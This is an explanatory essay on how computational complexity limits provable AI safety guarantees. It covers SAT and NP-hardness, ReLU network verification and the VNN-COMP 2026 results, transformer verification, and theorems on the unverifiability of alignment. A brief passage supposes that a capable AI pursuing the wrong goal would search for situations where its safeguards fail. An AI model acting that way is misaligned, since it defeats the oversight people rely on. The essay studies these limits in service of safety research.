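# Computational complexity and the foundations of AI safety guarantees

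## What a safety guarantee is, and what makes a problem intractable

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. It matters to AI safety because some researchers want AI systems whose safety they can prove. Unlike testing, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, including those an attacker might choose. But many of the computations these proofs require belong to families of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

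### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions, supported by a proof or a proven probability bound. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a neural network that controls an insulin pump, the specification might be that the pump never delivers more than two units an hour, whatever readings come in. The assumptions are what the proof takes for granted, such as the range of readings the sensor can produce, or a match between the analysed software and the software in the pump. The proof or bound is the evidence, and checking it takes computer time and often expert labour.

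Each of these can fail while the others hold. If two units an hour is too much for a small child, a correct proof leaves the child unprotected. If the proof would take a century to check, the hospital has no more reason to trust the pump today than it had without the proof. Improving one part can also weaken another, so when a researcher announces a guarantee that is much easier to check, it is worth asking whether it relies on a stronger assumption or a narrower specification.

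Guarantees also cover different things. Some concern a single trained network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed and open to inspection. Others concern an oversight procedure, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one. These guarantees describe the procedure's outcome if the participants play well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research agenda on such procedures, and its *Computational Complexity Theory* lists what theorists might establish about them: when they have desirable equilibria (outcomes in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone), when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can get.

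A guarantee about a learning algorithm covers every model the algorithm might produce from data of a certain kind. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a companion agenda, motivates such guarantees by noting that a model can do well on the loss (the error score) it trained on and still act unsafely in a different setting. Finally, a guarantee can cover a whole system design, meaning the AI, its surroundings, and the equipment meant to shut it off. The public would most like this kind of guarantee, but it needs the most assumptions.

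Vanessa Kosoy is an independent researcher who works on a mathematical theory of agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, she describes the hope of proving that particular algorithms are safe, or at least of basing their safety on conjectures with very strong evidence, as cryptographers do. A typical security proof in cryptography shows that anyone who breaks the cipher could also solve some mathematical problem quickly. Trust in the cipher then depends on the assumptions that the problem is hard and that the model describes the attacker correctly. Course slides from MIT give the most basic assumption of this kind, which is that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate such a function efficiently, but no efficient algorithm can invert it with more than a negligible chance of success. One candidate is cubing a number modulo the product of two large primes.

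Cryptographic guarantees can fail even when the mathematics is sound, because the assumptions around it may be false. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reviews the methods that the Snowden leaks revealed at the US National Security Agency, including hardware bugs planted in intercepted post, stolen keys and backdoors in widely used software. He concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important influences on whether a system is secure. The underlying conjectures can also fail. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes an attack from August 2026, found with acknowledged AI assistance. Preliminary estimates put the work needed to recover a key below the thresholds set by NIST, the US standards body. AI safety starts from a weaker position, because mathematicians have looked for fast factoring methods for centuries, while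 nobody has tested a formal definition of "does no harm" to a comparable extent.

### One formula, several degrees of hardness

A single example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Consider the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

in which each letter is either true or false. The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true. Here one does: a true, b false, c true. Checking that takes a few seconds. Finding it by brute force means going through up to eight assignments, and with n variables there are 2^n of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a sense of the scale: a binary numeral of 60 digits denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A computer that tried one assignment per second would therefore run out of universe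 at about 60 variables, and a computer a billion times faster would get only about 30 variables further.

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n^2 or n^3. This is polynomial time, and the problems that have such an algorithm form the class P. The running time in question is the worst case,

t(n) = max { time(x) : x has length n },

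so one slow input of each length is enough to spoil it. Evaluating a formula on a given assignment is in P. Trying all 2^n assignments takes exponential time.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of extra information that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. coNP is the class in which every "no" has a certificate. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is a coNP question because one satisfying assignment refutes the claim, but nobody knows a short way to confirm it that works for all formulas. Adding the clauses (not a or b) and (a or c) to the formula above makes it unsatisfiable. A sceptic can confirm this by checking all eight assignments, but a formula with 300 variables has 2^300 assignments, which is too many to check.

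Safety claims tend to have the same form as coNP problems. For example, a single bad reading disproves the claim "No reading makes the pump exceed its limit", but confirming the claim requires accounting for every possible reading.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-hard, because any NP problem can be rewritten as a formula in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give fast algorithms for many scheduling, routing and design problems, and for finding a bad input to a neural network, which is also NP-hard.

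The formula can also be turned into a game in which two players take turns setting the variables, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to make it false. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a typical problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A winning strategy must include a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might make, so it can be exponentially long when written out in full, and there is no obvious short certificate that such a strategy exists.

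Other problems cannot be solved with any amount of time or memory. One example comes from first-order logic, in which variables stand for objects in a possibly infinite domain and formulas can say "for every" and "there exists". First-order logic is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can decide which of its formulas are valid, or true under every interpretation. Lecture slides from the University of Buenos Aires trace this conclusion to the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s.

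Undecidability has been proved, but the hardness of SAT is only believed. Theorists can prove that P differs from the class of problems solvable in exponential time, but nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. In late November 2026, the Polish broadcaster RMF24's article *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* still described P versus NP as open and said that most computer scientists expect the two to differ. Most hardness results therefore show only that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem in question on every input.

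Even a proof that settled whether P equals NP might not tell us whether SAT can be solved in practice. Richard Lipton (2014), in *Could we have felt evidence for SDP P*, points out that P could equal NP with a best algorithm for SAT that takes n^(2^1000) steps, which is too slow to be useful. P and NP could also differ while SAT takes only n^(log n) steps. With 100 variables and logarithms to base 2, that is about 2 × 10^13 steps, which would take about five hours at a billion steps per second. With 1,000 variables, it would take about 25 trillion years.

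On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since 1979. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026), a Czech report on the proofs, stresses that the result does not imply P ≠ NP and notes that no thorough review by human mathematicians was yet on public record. It also reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

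A claim pointing in a different direction has much weaker support. *Another AI Breakthrough*, by the newsletter writer Twyman, relays a chatbot's summary of an AI-found algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three entries per clause. If correct, the algorithm would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the work for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. It would still leave P versus NP open. The conjecture's proposers were among those reviewing the claim.

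### Why hard problems often get solved

SAT may be hard in the worst case, but engineers routinely solve enormous formulas. Gwern's essay gives some figures, though none are recent. In 2012 a planning program solved a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the planning problem into a formula. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but researchers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the optimal length.

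Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm handles every instance. The instances that come from circuit design or logistics are a small and unusual part of the whole, so they can be easy without contradicting the theory. It is less clear why they are easy. Lipton (2017), in *A panel on P vs NP*, describes a panel of specialists that still had this question on its list for discussion. Aaronson (2019), in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, remarks that for every practical person who finds it obvious that P ≠ NP "in real life", he meets another who finds the opposite obvious, partly because SAT solvers work so well.

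A problem is hard on average if no efficient algorithm solves most instances drawn from a stated distribution. This is a stronger condition than worst-case hardness, and a problem can be hard in the worst case without meeting it. The blog post *Reasons to care* (2013) raises the theoretical possibility that P and NP differ but every NP problem is easy on average. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson thinks it almost certain that one can generate 3-SAT instances nearly all of which are hard, an assumption on which modern cryptography depends. His example is finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), which is as hard on average as in the worst case and translates easily into 3-SAT. A problem that is easy in practice is therefore easy for instances from a particular source, and may not be easy for instances from another.

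Deep learning is in a similar position. Kosoy tells Petillo that training a network on arbitrary data is intractable, even when the network could represent the correct answer exactly, but that training still succeeds on a great variety of real data. She suspects that some general property of the world explains this, perhaps the way it decomposes into parts, but no one has described that property mathematically. A trained network is a learned heuristic, a procedure that usually works but comes with no proof that it does. A SAT solver runs out of time on a hard instance, so its user knows it has not found an answer, whereas a trained network produces an output in its usual fraction of a second even when the instance is hard.

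Some writers have tried to draw a reassuring conclusion from complexity theory, and Gwern's essay is mainly a reply to them. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that if designing intelligence is a problem whose difficulty grows with the square of its size, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. In Gwern's reconstruction, the general argument is that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse and can be solved only at small sizes. The best agent would therefore solve slightly larger instances than its rivals, earn slightly more, and change little in the long run.

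Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises. The hardness results concern exact, general, worst-case solutions, which agents seldom need. They also leave out constant factors, so one agent can be a thousand times faster than another even when both face the same growth curve. Small advantages can decide contests and then accumulate. By Gwern's figures, a chess program that scores 94% against the best human player in single games would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Software can also copy itself, which is enough to refute Naam's argument that each successor would be less capable than the last.

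The reply works against the argument it targets, but it does not establish that AI will become powerful, and Gwern asks for a far more detailed analysis from anyone who wants to establish limits on how powerful AI can become. For safety guarantees, the reply is rather discouraging. A guarantee that covers all inputs cannot rely on imperfect heuristics, even though a capable system can succeed with them as long as they are better than everyone else's. According to AISI's learning-theory agenda, a method that succeeds in the average case can fail when the inputs shift or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt.

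### Ways round hardness

One response is to restrict the instances. Every clause of the small formula above has two entries, and computers can solve all such formulas in polynomial time by following chains of implication (if a then c, if c then not b). With three entries per clause, the problem is NP-hard again. Restricting the instances loses no rigour, but one must then show that the system of interest has the restricted form.

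Another way to deal with an intractable problem is to approximate the answer. In the set cover problem, the goal is to choose as few subsets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain all n items. Aaronson explains in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* that a simple greedy method always comes within a factor of ln(n) of the best answer, and that a polynomial-time method that improved on this factor by any fixed percentage would prove P = NP. So, assuming P ≠ NP, we know exactly how much precision an efficient method must give up in the worst case. In a safety proof, the direction of the error also matters. An overestimate of the largest dose a pump can deliver can still be used to show that the pump is safe, but an underestimate could hide an overdose.

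A guarantee can also hold only with high probability, which can mean two different things. The probability may come from random numbers that an algorithm draws itself, in which case the error bound can hold for every input. As Gwern notes, repeating such an algorithm a few times makes an error less likely than a hardware fault from a cosmic ray. The probability may instead be over the inputs, as in the claim that a system behaves well on 99.9% of them. That claim also assumes that future inputs will resemble the sample.

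One can also ask for a certificate and leave the search to somebody else, who may use any method, including an untrustworthy AI. For the VP and VNP proofs, for example, both companies supplied versions in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's version. A reader has to trust only the checkers and the formal statement of what was proved, not the model that found the proof. However, short certificates may not exist, and most theorists expect that they do not for coNP questions in general.

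That leaves reliance on a conjecture, the cryptographers' way. It makes strong conclusions affordable, and the guarantee lasts as long as the conjecture does.

### Bayes' rule and Solomonoff induction

Several proposals for safe AI depend on a system that knows how uncertain it is, and the standard account of that is Bayesian. One starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the probability afterwards:

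P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal prior probability, and comes up heads three times. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair coin does it with probability 1/8, so the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 1 / (1 + 1/8), or 8/9. The hard part is computing P(d), the probability of the data, which is a sum over all the hypotheses. If a hypothesis consists of n yes-or-no facts, the sum has 2^n terms, the same as the number of assignments in a SAT problem with n variables, and exact inference takes exponential time in general. Choosing actions based on such probabilities is also NP-hard when some of the actions are irreversible.

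Bayes' rule does not specify how to choose the prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the programs a computer could run, and a program p of length ℓ(p) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight. This formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. To predict the next bit in a sequence, one keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far and compares the total weight of those that output 1 next with that of those that output 0. Solomonoff induction is the ideal in much theoretical work on AI, but it is uncomputable. As Kosoy explains to Petillo, some of the programs loop forever, and by Turing's result on the halting problem no algorithm can identify all of them. Limiting the running time removes that obstacle, but there are still 2^n candidate programs of n bits to try, and a limit short enough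 to make each trial fast may exclude the program that fits the world best.

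## Verifying a trained neural network

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function, so one can ask whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. For the insulin pump, the region contains every reading the sensor can produce, and the forbidden outputs are doses above two units an hour.

Most research on this question concerns ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The neuron is active if its sum is zero or more, and inactive otherwise. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can analyse quickly. Verification is difficult because this set changes from input to input.

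### Writing a formula as a network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, in the paper that introduced a verification program called Reluplex, argued that the question is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. The small formula used earlier shows how this works:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. The clause (a or b) fails only if both letters are 0, and ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other three. The other clauses work the same way, which gives one penalty for each clause:

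ReLU(1 − a − b), ReLU(a − c), ReLU(b + c − 1)

An assignment makes the formula true exactly when all the penalties are zero. But a network also accepts fractions. Setting a, b and c to 1/2 makes every penalty zero, and would still do so after we add the two clauses that make the formula unsatisfiable. So the network needs an extra part that rejects any input other than 0 and 1.

To restrict x to values near 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small number. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1, the result is between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this is false. If ε is 0.1 and x is 0.5, both terms are zero, so x meets the condition despite being far from 0 and 1. They instead use ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz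 and colleagues had already published a different repair by then.

A second gap was in the proof that the problem belongs to NP, although the claim itself was correct. Membership in NP requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the certificate, but an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no limit on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are active, at one bit per neuron. Given that list, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a matching bad input, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. It also follows that whenever a bad input exists, one with a manageable number of digits exists too.

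The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, a computer can answer the question in polynomial time by trying every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, however many weights the network has.

One might hope that very simple networks escape, but mostly they do not. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For the formula above, their construction gives

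g(a, b, c) = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| + |c − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − c) − ReLU(b + c − 1)

where each |x − 1/2| is the sum of two ReLUs, so there are nine in all. For inputs between 0 and 1, g can reach 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty vanishes, as happens at a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. After adding the two extra clauses we have eleven neurons and an output that never reaches 1.5, and proving this amounts to proving that the longer formula is unsatisfiable. The problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant must come from a set of three numbers, one negative, one zero and one positive.

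### Bounding and branching

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how verification tools work. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between −1 and 2, and suppose the output must never exceed 1.2.

The method that requires the least computation calculates a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. Since x lies in [−1, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−2, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives a range of [−1, 2] for f. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the requirement. f could reach 2 only if the first neuron output 2, which requires x = 2, and the second output 0, which requires x ≤ 1, but no input meets both conditions.

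Splitting the inputs at 0 and 1 removes the problem, because on each piece we know which neurons are active:

- Below 0, neither neuron is active, so f = 0.
- Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, so f = x.
- Above 1, both are active, so f = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the requirement holds.

Better tools make fewer splits by using linear bound propagation, which carries linear formulas through the network instead of the plain numbers used by the simpler method. If a neuron's sum z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In our example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 and ReLU(x − 1) ≥ α(x − 1). With α = 2/3, the terms in x cancel when we subtract, so f is at most 4/3. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of −1/3. This narrows the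 range from [−1, 2] to [−1/3, 4/3] without any splitting, because the formulas for both neurons depend on the same x.

An upper bound of 4/3 is above 1.2, so the tool has to split, but one split at x = 0 is enough. For x below 0, f is 0. For x above 0, the first neuron contributes exactly x, and using a slope of 1 for the second neuron's lower bound gives f ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.

Branch and bound repeats these steps on a large scale. The tool first computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the requirement. Otherwise, it picks an uncertain neuron or an input, splits the problem in two, and bounds each half. It drops every branch in which the bounds prove the requirement and keeps splitting the others. If it finds a real violation along the way, it reports that input as a counterexample. In the worst case, it drops no branches early. A network with 300 ReLUs allows up to 2^300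 activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Usually many of them cannot occur (in our example, the second neuron is never active without the first), and a good bound can eliminate an enormous number at once, though it is not guaranteed to.

### What the tools can verify

Researchers have held an annual competition for these tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. The organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

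Much of this depends on branching. The organisers' report includes a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs.

A classic test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The first attempts to verify their properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The table gives the winner's results on ACAS Xu and some other sets of problems.

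| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image generators for driving scenes (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
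| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, yet the tool settled all but one of their problems. These networks have only five inputs, and a tool can divide a five-dimensional region much more easily than one with thousands of dimensions. Time limits also differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

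The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network represents its function. One set of problems comes from the program Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Training can make a network easier to verify, but at some loss of accuracy. Kaulen, one of the report's lead authors, contributed image classifiers that he had trained to be verifiable. One of them labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the test images that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 leaves the correct label in place. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for another network of the same design are only 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with these networks, about 5% of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

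One benchmark uses the construction from the hardness proof to encode 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks. One of the tools, Vibecheck, settled all of them. So verification tools, like SAT solvers, can do better in practice than worst-case theory suggests, at least at this size. Vibecheck's two developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It came second overall, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded wrong answers.

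A 94% success rate is not the chance of verifying an arbitrary network, because the people who propose the benchmarks choose the networks and time limits, and participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. Some proposers, however, make their benchmarks harder by removing the easy cases first. The networks in the competition are also much smaller than commercial language models, which have billions of parameters. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the vision transformers have two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters.

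The properties are also narrow. Many require that small changes to one particular picture leave its label unchanged, so a proof for that picture does not apply to other pictures. The sentence classifiers, which are meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human or asks it for medical advice, come closest to the concerns of AI safety. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier checks that every point in a box around a sentence and some of its paraphrases is classified correctly. The proof does not ensure that the next paraphrase a user types will land inside the box. The hard part of understanding language is now specifying the box, and the verifier does not check that specification.

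Finally, the verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Many verification algorithms are also based on exact real arithmetic, while the network runs on a processor that rounds, so a case very close to the boundary can come out differently on real hardware. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. The organisers do not yet have such a check for proofs, but one of their long-term goals is for every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can verify.

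### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that read sequences and use attention heads to decide which positions in the sequence to draw information from. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin proved that verifying even simple properties of one class of transformers, those with unique hard attention, is EXPSPACE-complete. Their peer-reviewed paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Theorists have proved that these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-hardness alone rules out such an algorithm only if an unproved conjecture is true.

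The paper's title, *Transformers are inherently succinct*, suggests why. A small transformer can describe a set of sequences that would need a vastly larger description in more traditional formalisms, and a verifier has to account for everything the transformer encodes.

The result has two limits. It assumes unique hard attention, in which each head copies from the single position that matches best, whereas the heads in ordinary language models take a weighted average over many positions. It also concerns inputs of any length, but a deployed model has a maximum prompt length. If we only ask about prompts up to that length, the question is back in NP, because a bad prompt is a certificate that anyone can check by running the model. The problem is still hard in general, but the tools above can often solve problems with this kind of hardness.

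In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the models get it right. These bounds guarantee average performance but do not rule out a wrong answer on a particular list.

The most direct proof runs the model on every possible list and counts the correct answers. This gives an exact bound, but the number of cases grows quickly. Lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 already make 64^4 cases, or about 16.8 million, and each further number multiplies that by 64. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works. For example, if the weights show that attention always favours larger numbers by some margin, one argument can cover many lists. But each such step replaces an exact quantity with a conservative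 bound, so the proven accuracy falls below the real accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and the bounds were tighter when that understanding matched the weights more closely. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, the small irregularities in trained weights that fit no explanation. A proof must allow for the worst-case effect of these errors, and the allowances accumulate from one step to the next. In a model with many layers, they could make the bound useless, which is one reason some researchers prefer mechanistic estimates without a proof.

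### Can anyone verify alignment at all?

Some authors argue that nobody can ever verify that an advanced AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. They rely on theorems of the form "no algorithm gives the right answer for every system of this kind". Such theorems are often correct. Whether they matter to a developer depends on which systems "every" covers, because a developer wants to verify one system and has some control over how it is built.

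The broadest theorem, Henry Rice's from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of input-output behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose the pump's program first runs any program M and then delivers an overdose. The pump's program is dangerous exactly if M eventually stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it will ever deliver an overdose would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

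Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made essentially this argument about superintelligent AI in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. According to Großmann's summary, they show that for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can decide at run time whether an action will cause harm.

The mathematics is undisputed, but the result applies only to a verifier that must handle all programs and always give an answer. It does not rule out a verifier that may return "don't know", or one that works only on programs a developer has written in a form it can handle. For example, a pump controller that computes a dose and then outputs the smaller of that dose and two units is easy to verify, however it computes the dose, provided that the computation finishes. Rice's theorem also does not apply to a ReLU network of fixed size, for which the procedure described earlier always gives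 an answer, though slowly.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) disputes a 2025 argument by Melo and colleagues that the obstacle to universal verification disappears if we build only finite systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, and concludes that universal verification remains impossible even if we restrict ourselves to finite machines.

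Here "every" ranges over all finite structures. The computer that runs a particular AI is one finite structure, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed structure, though deciding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Melo and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on this point, at least for a system that does not change. Practitioners also already work under the paper's trilemma, which states that no verifier of highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable. The tools in the competition lose completeness whenever they run out of time.

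Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves, proving that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification. The paper concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting certification. This does not follow for a system that installs an update only with a proof that the update is safe, because such a system can keep changing as long as it finds proofs. It will sometimes reject safe updates because it cannot prove them safe, which may be a serious disadvantage in a competitive market. Gumbau Mezquita does discuss software that carries its own proofs, but treats it as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than that lasting certification is impossible for systems that keep changing.

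A program that checks a finished proof of safety can be small and simple, so a general AI's supervisor doesn't always have to be another general AI, which would need a supervisor of its own. It may have to be one if it must work out by itself whether a system is safe.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues from complexity theory instead. It is also a preprint, and the formal check it announced for its core theorems was unfinished when it appeared. Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete by turning each Boolean formula into a policy that is safe exactly if the formula is true under every assignment. This is close to the result on ReLU networks, but it concerns proving that a policy is safe rather than finding a violation. The same qualification applies, because the result covers every policy that an expressive architecture can represent.

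Yao then extends the theorem to systems that may make some errors. This would be a much more serious result, but the extension covers only tolerances smaller than the smallest nonzero error rate a system can have. If a system has 100 yes-or-no inputs and all combinations are equally likely, failing on one combination gives an error rate of 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), so requiring a lower rate means requiring perfection. This threshold shrinks exponentially as systems grow more expressive, so for complex systems a realistic target such as one failure in a billion lies far above it, where the theorem does not apply. Yao claims instead that such targets fall in the intractable zone for any sufficiently complex system. Yet even plain testing gives some assurance here, since three billion independent trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below one in a billion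 on the kind of inputs tested.

Another of Yao's theorems states that safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all possible weight settings, so training would almost never produce one. As stated, this cannot be right for a bounded range of inputs. The function f above never exceeds 1 on [−1, 2], so if the output limit is 1.5, every sufficiently small change to the weights leaves the network safe, and these changes fill a region of positive volume.

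Yao's defence of worst-case analysis deserves more weight. A capable system that pursues the wrong goal will search for situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average behaviour offers little assurance. This is a good reason to want guarantees that cover every input, but not to want a verifier that works on every possible network. Yao lists two ways to keep guarantees achievable, which are to limit systems to what we can verify or to find designs that are safe by construction.

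Großmann's November 2026 position paper, which has no stated venue, is the most careful of the three. He collects many of these theorems and adds that they are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. He still thinks worst-case analysis is appropriate for anyone who wants general guarantees, since rare failures add up when millions of people use a system. He also cites a cryptographic result showing that, for some language models, no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

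His main claim is that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. This seems right, but mainly because the problem hasn't been specified, rather than because of complexity theory. Even a fast verifier needs a defined set of inputs to check and outputs to rule out. Nobody has written down which inputs "open-ended" conditions include or agreed on which outputs an "aligned" system must never produce.

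Some safety requirements can be verified without analyzing the network. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a short paper in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference, announces another hardness result, for simplified forms of self-verification. It also proposes safety limits that hardware enforces independently of the software. An insulin pump, for example, might have a valve that physically cannot pass more than two units an hour. The proof then concerns only the valve, however complicated the network is. This works because the harm passes through one channel that engineers can measure and close. It is much less clear where to place such a limit on a system that acts mainly by talking to people or writing software.

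## Estimating a network's behaviour without a proof

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, are trying to estimate a network's behaviour when a proof about it would be too long to find. They want to compute a best guess from the network's weights and revise it whenever someone points out structure that the guess left out.

Such a guess can be much more precise than a proof. Suppose a calculation leaves out 100 small terms, each of them +1 or −1. A proof has to allow for every sign being the same, so it can only place the total between −100 and 100. Treating the signs as independent coin flips gives a guess of zero, with a typical error of about 10. The irregularities that weakened the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues pose much the same problem. But the guess will be badly wrong if something makes the signs agree.

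### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we know nothing about how two events are related, we multiply their probabilities to guess how often both happen, and we drop that guess if we later find a connection.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln(N), so the rule predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many overall. Correcting for known relationships between x and x + 2 (for instance, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd) raises the estimate by about 30%. The rule predicts just as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but this is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. Correcting for that reduces the estimate to a single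 pair, 2 and 3.

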